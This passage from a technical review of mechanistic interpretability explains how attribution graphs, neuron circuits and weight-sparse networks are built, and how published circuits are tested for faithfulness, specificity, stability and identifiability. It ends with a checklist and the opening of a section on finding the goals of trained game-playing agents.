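Marks and colleagues averaged their circuits over many prompts, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Anthropic researchers described the attribution graph method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

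The researchers first build a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLP neurons. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a_k holds the strengths of the features that read at layer k, the substitute for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

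A model often repeats the same feature in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but possibly less accurate. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

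On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original, because small errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best replacement for an 18-layer research model on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same top prediction half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error at every layer and position, the attention weights, and the divisors used in normalisation. They then insert these values into the replacement model as constants, which makes its output match the original's exactly. Because the method guarantees this match, it doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

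With attention and normalisation frozen, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w(s → t) is the total weight of all direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. A target's incoming edges add up to its input. The table shows this for a feature that promotes the word "Austin", using invented numbers.

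| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 59% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 24% |
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Error | – | – | −0.3 | 7% |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 100% |

The shares ignore the signs of the edges, and researchers use them to prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the researchers multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. If "Dallas" provides half the input to "Texas", then its influence on the "Austin" feature is 0.10 directly plus 0.5 × 0.59 through "Texas", or about 0.39. When A is the matrix of all the shares, the influence of every node on every other is

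B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths with two edges, A³ paths with three, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that together have about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold.

The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, in a prompt for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they group the three features into one supernode. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

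Finally, the researchers test the graph by intervening in the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised it from similar sentences.

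The graph had both indirect and direct routes to "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". The word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, including "Austin". There were also direct edges from Dallas to "Austin", which is what a memorised association would look like.

The interventions supported the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model write words that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

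The Sacramento result is the strongest of these. Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph, but it does not force the model's output to match. However, to get a clear effect, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength instead of just setting them to zero. One likely reason is that the features carry only part of the signal.

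Parallel routes also appear when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". It uses one set of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The second set includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into this, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

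### How often the graphs help

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies come from that quarter. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest gap in these graphs is attention. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out how the model found the word that followed "Aunt" last time, which is the step that makes this an induction circuit. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features marking option B as correct, but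 does not show how the model picked out 1945.

Error nodes can also hide a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Features that stay inactive don't appear in a graph by default, even if their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless other features, such as those for a famous name, suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

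It is also hard to get from one prompt to a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. There wasn't one, because the transcoder had split the job among many narrower features.

They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of ablating it (1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly). The test covered a narrow range of layers. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original model shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged further with each layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

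Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia where anyone can explore the graphs. The library computes and displays the graphs and runs interventions, but only for models that already have trained transcoders.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

The comparison that favoured features, with fewer than 100 nodes against about 1,500 neurons, depended on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted every entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including the entries of an MLP block's output vector. The block's last step multiplies its neurons' activations by the matrix W₂, so a single active neuron can change every entry of the output, and a circuit built from those entries needs a great many of them.

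Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B with neurons in the usual sense, the numbers just before W₂. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still slightly larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap.

About 100 neurons were then enough to control which verb form the model chose, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Completeness here means that ablating the circuit's neurons removes the behaviour. The results also held when the researchers scored neurons without corrupted prompts, which is useful for behaviours that have no natural matched pair of prompts.

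Next they traced the capitals task in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

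One neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a similar effect across all 50 questions. Varying this neuron's strength alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So a different model, studied without any learned features, seems to use much the same steps as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steering results are independent evidence for this, but the grouping is not, because the researchers knew the earlier result when they chose the 23 neurons.

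These findings weaken the case for learning a feature list before looking for a circuit, because neurons give circuits of about the same size without the training a list requires or the errors it introduces. Ameisen and colleagues had found their features better than neurons on every measure, but in that comparison they set all the weaker neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that *Circuit Tracing* does not report a simpler comparison that uses the same tracing method and only replaces the features with neurons.

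Features could still be easier to understand than neurons. A test of circuit size doesn't measure whether a person can understand the parts, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand. The connections are a bigger problem, since it took about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to pass 80% faithfulness. A follow-up from April 2026, *ADAG*, automates describing such graphs.

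### Networks trained with few connections

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron has a connection to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks with far fewer connections. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The idea is that a network with few connections will not spread one concept over many neurons.

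The networks are small transformers trained on Python code. To measure how tangled they were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that require the network to choose between two possible next tokens. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed the task well. A node is one neuron, one entry (channel) of an attention head's vectors, or one point where the network reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

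The search learns a mask that gives each node a number τ and keeps the node if τ is positive. Otherwise, the researchers fix the node at its average value over the training data. Training adjusts the τ values to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. Because the mask is either on or off for each node, it has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The final score is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

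Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary network that was equally good at predicting code. The circuits were also necessary, since removing only their few nodes badly damaged performance.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit contains no error nodes or frozen attention weights.

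A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error in the sparse network, as expected from the circuit. Few circuit studies have led to such specific predictions of new errors.

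The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Harder tasks still involved neurons with several roles. The small circuits also depended on choosing a task first. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a person might find it by reading the weights alone. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task.

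At a fixed total size, setting more of a network's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse network also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary one of the same ability. The researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match ordinary ones in efficiency.

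The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse network alongside "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two networks at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change into the ordinary one, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing networks and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

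### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Training needed | What it leaves unexplained | Size of a published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | SAEs for every layer | SAE errors | 86 nodes, with a faithfulness of 0.21 |
| Attribution graphs | A cross-layer transcoder | Transcoder errors and the choice of where to attend | 55 nodes for one acronym prompt |
| Neuron circuits | None | The choice of where to attend | 257 neurons for one question |
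| Weight-sparse networks | A new network, at 100–1,000 times the usual cost | Little within the circuit | 12 nodes for closing a string |

The circuits do different tasks in different models, so their sizes are only a rough guide to readability. The acronym graph, for example, had a completeness score of 0.70 at 55 nodes and 0.87 at 236, so making it simpler also made it less complete.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers train it once per model and can then trace any number of prompts. Neuron tracing doesn't need this training, but it relies on a separate system to describe the neurons, and RelP freezes attention just as attribution graphs do.

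Only the weight-sparse circuits account for every step, including attention, in terms that a person can check. But they explain specially built networks, and bridges have so far transferred only two signals to an ordinary four-layer network. For a model already in use, the realistic choice is between features and neurons. It depends mainly on whether the labels for learned features are enough better than those for neurons to justify the features' errors and the resources needed to learn them.

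## Testing whether the circuit is the right explanation

A circuit with readable labels can still be the wrong explanation. It might produce the right answer in a different way from the full model, or consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything it does. Researchers can test for both problems, and the simplest tests need only a few runs of the model with some parts ablated.

### Faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and minimality

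Suppose a search on GPT-2 small returns a circuit with 325 of the model's 32,491 edges. The table gives invented results for it.

| Set-up | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 95% |
| Circuit alone, everything else ablated | 3 | 90% |
| Everything ablated | −1 | 10% |
| Circuit ablated, everything else intact | 0 | 19% |
| Random set of the same size ablated | 2.5 | 76% |

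Normalised faithfulness, the score from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, places the circuit C on a scale from the fully ablated model ∅ at 0 to the full model M at 1:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)] = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8

A score well above 1 is also a failure, because the circuit then outperforms the model it should explain.

Sufficiency is the accuracy of the circuit alone, here 90%. For necessity, the researcher removes the circuit and measures the damage. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the harm from removing a random set of the same size and type:

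necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / full accuracy = (76 − 19) / 95 = 0.6

A value near 0 would mean that the circuit matters no more than other parts of the model.

Minimality is often measured only as the share of the model's edges that are in the circuit, here 325 / 32,491 = 1%. A small share doesn't show that every edge in the circuit is necessary.

Faithfulness is hard to interpret on a single prompt. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose faithfulness was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1. When they allowed more edges, the distance rose to about 80. The likely cause is that faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.05 and the circuit's is 0.55, faithfulness is 11, although the two effects differ by only 0.5. Across many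 prompts, the worst scores came where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the difference between the two effects was usually smaller there. Averaging the effects before dividing gives such prompts less weight than averaging the ratios.

### Comparing the circuit with chance

A faithfulness of 0.8 sounds high, but the number alone doesn't say whether an arbitrary circuit would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

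- Equivalence: over many prompts, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

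They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs.

| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

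About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness. The only natural circuits that passed any of the tests came from toy models.

These circuits are still far from arbitrary. The ones for IOI and Greater-Than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four natural circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model.

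Removal tests can mislead, however. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference. A test with too few prompts would often miss a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would do so.

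### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because every task needs it. It can also be an average over examples that have little in common. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions.

They first found a separate circuit C_i for each of 1,000 examples, taking the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. The task's circuit S contained every node that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is then the share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

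reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

For specificity, they removed each task's circuit in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on task A:

specificity gap = loss from removing A's own circuit − average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is only 2 points. The table shows the actual results, along with median reuse.

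| Parts and search method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were thus consistent across examples but barely specific. Neuron circuits were more specific but changed from one example to the next, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much the same way in a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B.

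The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Even removing only the components that two tasks did not share rarely impaired just one task. Addition was the exception, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

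Some of the sharing may be real, because a model that reuses the same components for many tasks would have overlapping circuits even if the search were perfect. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise. Their circuits were also sets of nodes, so two circuits could overlap even if the tasks used the same blocks through different connections. The finding therefore best supports a warning against intervening on whole components, since disabling an MLP block because it belongs to the circuit for one behaviour will probably damage other behaviours.

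The choice of search method made a large difference. To compare two circuits A and B, researchers use the Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 parts each that share 50 parts have a Jaccard index of 50/150 = 0.33. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. At the level of heads and blocks, the method affected the circuit more than the task did.

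### Stability when the search is repeated

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of uncertainty. They used bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set was as large as the original. They then ran the circuit search again. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks in three models. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise overlap of 0.56.

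Part of the variation comes from the model itself, because even with exact patching on GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. EAP's approximation added more noise, and its scores often varied by more than their average. Turning the averages into a circuit then amplifies small differences, because an edge just below the cut-off is left out.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search for the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Two of the resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three (an overlap of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Reporting the error rate of one circuit therefore wouldn't have shown that a very different circuit matched the model about as well.

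Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The index gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit could fall below 0.8 even if its most important edges stay the same.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

More data would reduce the noise in a search but might not lead to a single answer. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

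Many different circuits inside this network reproduced its outputs perfectly. A single circuit also had several consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out their steps. They checked each match with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value in both the network and the algorithm with the value from another input, then test whether their outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed every check, each in several places in the network. The algorithms use different intermediate steps, so they are rival explanations.

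We can't reliably infer from a network of this size how often the problem occurs in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for it in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence of random words, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each model and frequency condition, which produced 75 circuits.

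The circuits looked specialised. Those for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than those for words of different frequency, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. To see whether the difference mattered, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

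Edges that do something special for rare words should score well below 1. The five models averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, so edges that ACDC selected for only one kind of word helped almost as much with the others.

Repeated searches on words from the same frequency band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the prompts used to find the others as on its own. Interchange interventions between frequency bands also worked almost perfectly in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

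The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of common words right, while circuits for common words got only 71.7% of rarer words right. The paper attributes this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. The pattern mostly reversed in a repeat of the study on subject–verb agreement, though circuits with different structures again transferred well.

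A test unable to detect specialisation would also find none, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recalling the table relied on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can detect different mechanisms when the difference is this large, but it could still miss specialisation inside a component or at particular positions in the text.

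The result also depends on strict scoring, where only the connections that the search selected carry their normal values. Lenient scoring, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 points. The largest increase, from about 12% to about 97%, was for the connections shared by all five conditions in the largest model. The higher figure alone would suggest that those connections were nearly the whole mechanism. Under strict scoring, the set had to include every connection found in at least three of the five conditions before it did nearly as well as a full circuit.

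Two different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs gives much better evidence.

### Changing the prompts

A search can also make the opposite mistake and return one circuit that contains several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this deliberately by running a search on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

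| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Almost all its edges also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits, so it was mainly the two mechanisms combined. Someone who thought the prompts were all of one kind couldn't tell from its faithfulness scores that it contained two mechanisms.

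The same thing can happen between variants of what a person would call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI sentences or by changing active sentences to passive ones. For pairs of variants of the same task, they tested whether each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other. Of 136 comparisons in three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for the first item but 0.27 for the eighth.

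One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism could contain the other or the two could partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap would hardly have predicted these outcomes, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

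To avoid mixing different mechanisms in one circuit, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the edges that matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in OpenAI's weight-sparse networks. Since nobody can list every template, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that changing a circuit may have unexpected effects on sentences with new wording. In one case, an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs discouraged them in another sentence.

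Wu and colleagues' evidence is mostly about overlap, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found to be a poor guide to function. The transfer failures support the same concern more directly and show that the problem varies by task. Transfer worked in both directions in all nine comparisons for sequence completion, but in only 3 of the 21 for IOI. A claim about "the IOI circuit" should therefore name the sentence templates it covers.

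### Networks with a known circuit

The tests described so far don't compare a circuit with the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers whose internal computation is known in advance, so researchers can check a method against it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used ten of these models to test the faithfulness score itself, along with four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, for which people had already found circuits in pretrained language models.

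They started from each reference circuit and swapped some of its parts for parts outside it, which gave many circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness F on one set of prompts, as its closeness to the full model's output distribution. On other prompts they measured Q, which for most tasks was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. A pair is misranked if

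Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that choosing the more faithful circuit means choosing W, the one that reproduces the model's answers less well. The table gives the share of misranked pairs under two kinds of ablation, with the average loss in Q for those pairs in brackets.

| Task | Activations from another prompt | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (3 points) | 19.5% (15 points) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1 point) | 53.4% (26 points) |
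| InterpBench task 97 | 4.5% (12 points) | 18.2% (23 points) |
| InterpBench task 93 | 1.2% (2 points) | 70.1% (55 points) |

On InterpBench task 93, zero ablation also gave an altered circuit a higher score than the known correct one in 72% of comparisons.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to the ablation. Replacing everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works on unusual inputs. In a follow-up, restoring some of the model's normal signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs they had selected. That supports the explanation for those pairs but doesn't show how often it applies.

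F and Q disagree partly because F reflects the whole output distribution while Q depends only on the final answer, so they can differ without either being wrong. Q also always ablates with activations from other prompts, so the zero-ablation column partly measures how much two ablation methods disagree. And Q measures behaviour, so even a perfect Q would not prove that a circuit works the way the model does. The lower error rates in the first column are the fairer estimate for careful work, but they rise when the candidates come from real searches. Among the outputs of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method on the four language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked 13–24% of pairs.

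A small advantage in faithfulness is thus a weak reason to choose one circuit over another of the same size. A large advantage under zero ablation alone isn't a much stronger reason.

### The statistical critique

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that these failures have different causes and need different remedies. Some are estimation errors, which more data or a correction for multiple tests can reduce. Sometimes no explanation of the chosen type fits the network well. Sometimes the measurement doesn't match the claim, as when researchers show they can read a concept from a network's activations and then say that the network uses it. Sometimes several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this last problem, non-identifiability, the deepest because better estimates don't remove it.

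They propose treating an explanation e as a simple model that should answer questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. A typical question is what the output would be if a certain head were ablated. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation in the allowed class has the lowest error. If several do, the researcher should report all of them. Asking fewer questions can't help, because an explanation that answered every question correctly will still answer the remaining ones correctly. Asking new kinds of questions might separate the rivals, especially where a network has several routes to the same answer.

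The main proposed remedy for false discoveries is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights, either throughout or in only one block. If the real network's result beats those from all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. Passing this test isn't enough to show that a circuit is the right explanation, since many different circuits can explain the behaviour much better than chance.

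Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that better methods will fix these problems without a new statistical framework. They argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Another suggested solution is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. This rules out some circuits, but in the small networks many incompatible ones remained after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

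A third reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the network, so two circuits that do this equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues accept this as a reasonable position in the earlier study of small networks. One working circuit may be enough for someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know every route to it, since the model could use another after losing the first, as GPT-2 small does when it loses its Name Mover Heads.

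The framework is meant for testing claims and does not apply to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Much of its practical advice takes little extra compute to follow, because resampling can reuse saved activations and some controls need just one extra run of the model.

### A checklist for a published circuit

1. Does the paper state the prompts, the output measure and the ablation method, and do the results hold under more than one kind of ablation?
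2. Is faithfulness close to 1 when only the selected edges stay connected? A figure that keeps all of a component's connections can be far too high.
3. Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type?
4. Can some of the edges go without any loss?
5. Does removing the circuit hurt this task more than removing the circuits for other tasks does?
6. Do the same parts matter on most individual examples, or only on average?
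7. How much does the circuit change with resampled prompts and a different search method? An average overlap of 0.8 across 100 resamples is a reasonable target.
8. Does the circuit stay faithful on new templates and harder versions of the task? If not, the claim should cover only the prompts that the researchers tested.
9. If the paper says that two behaviours have different mechanisms, did the researchers test each circuit on the other behaviour?
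10. Does the same procedure find an equally convincing circuit in a network with random weights?
11. Did the explanation predict something new, such as an error that nobody had noticed? Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did this when it predicted failures on long lists.

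## Finding the goal of a trained agent

Suppose a network guides a mouse through mazes. When a wall blocks a left turn, knowing the circuit behind that turn doesn't tell us where the mouse will go, but knowing the network's goal, such as reaching the cheese, should.

Researchers have looked for goals mostly in agents that learned simple games through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying the right moves. In a game, researchers can usually tell what the agent did and what it should have done.

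### What a goal-level explanation has to show

A convincing explanation of this kind needs four things:

1. Researchers can read the target, such as the position of the cheese, from the network's activations.
2. Editing that representation sends the agent to a different target. This is the redirection test.
3. The account predicts what the agent will do in situations that played no part in finding it.
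4. It predicts better than a rival account made of separate habits, such as "approach cheese that is close" and "otherwise go up and right".

Researchers usually read an agent's target with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some fact from the network's activations. A successful probe is weak evidence on its own that the network uses that fact. The probe may have learned to work out the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on random networks or on the raw input for comparison. It may also pick up information that the network never uses.

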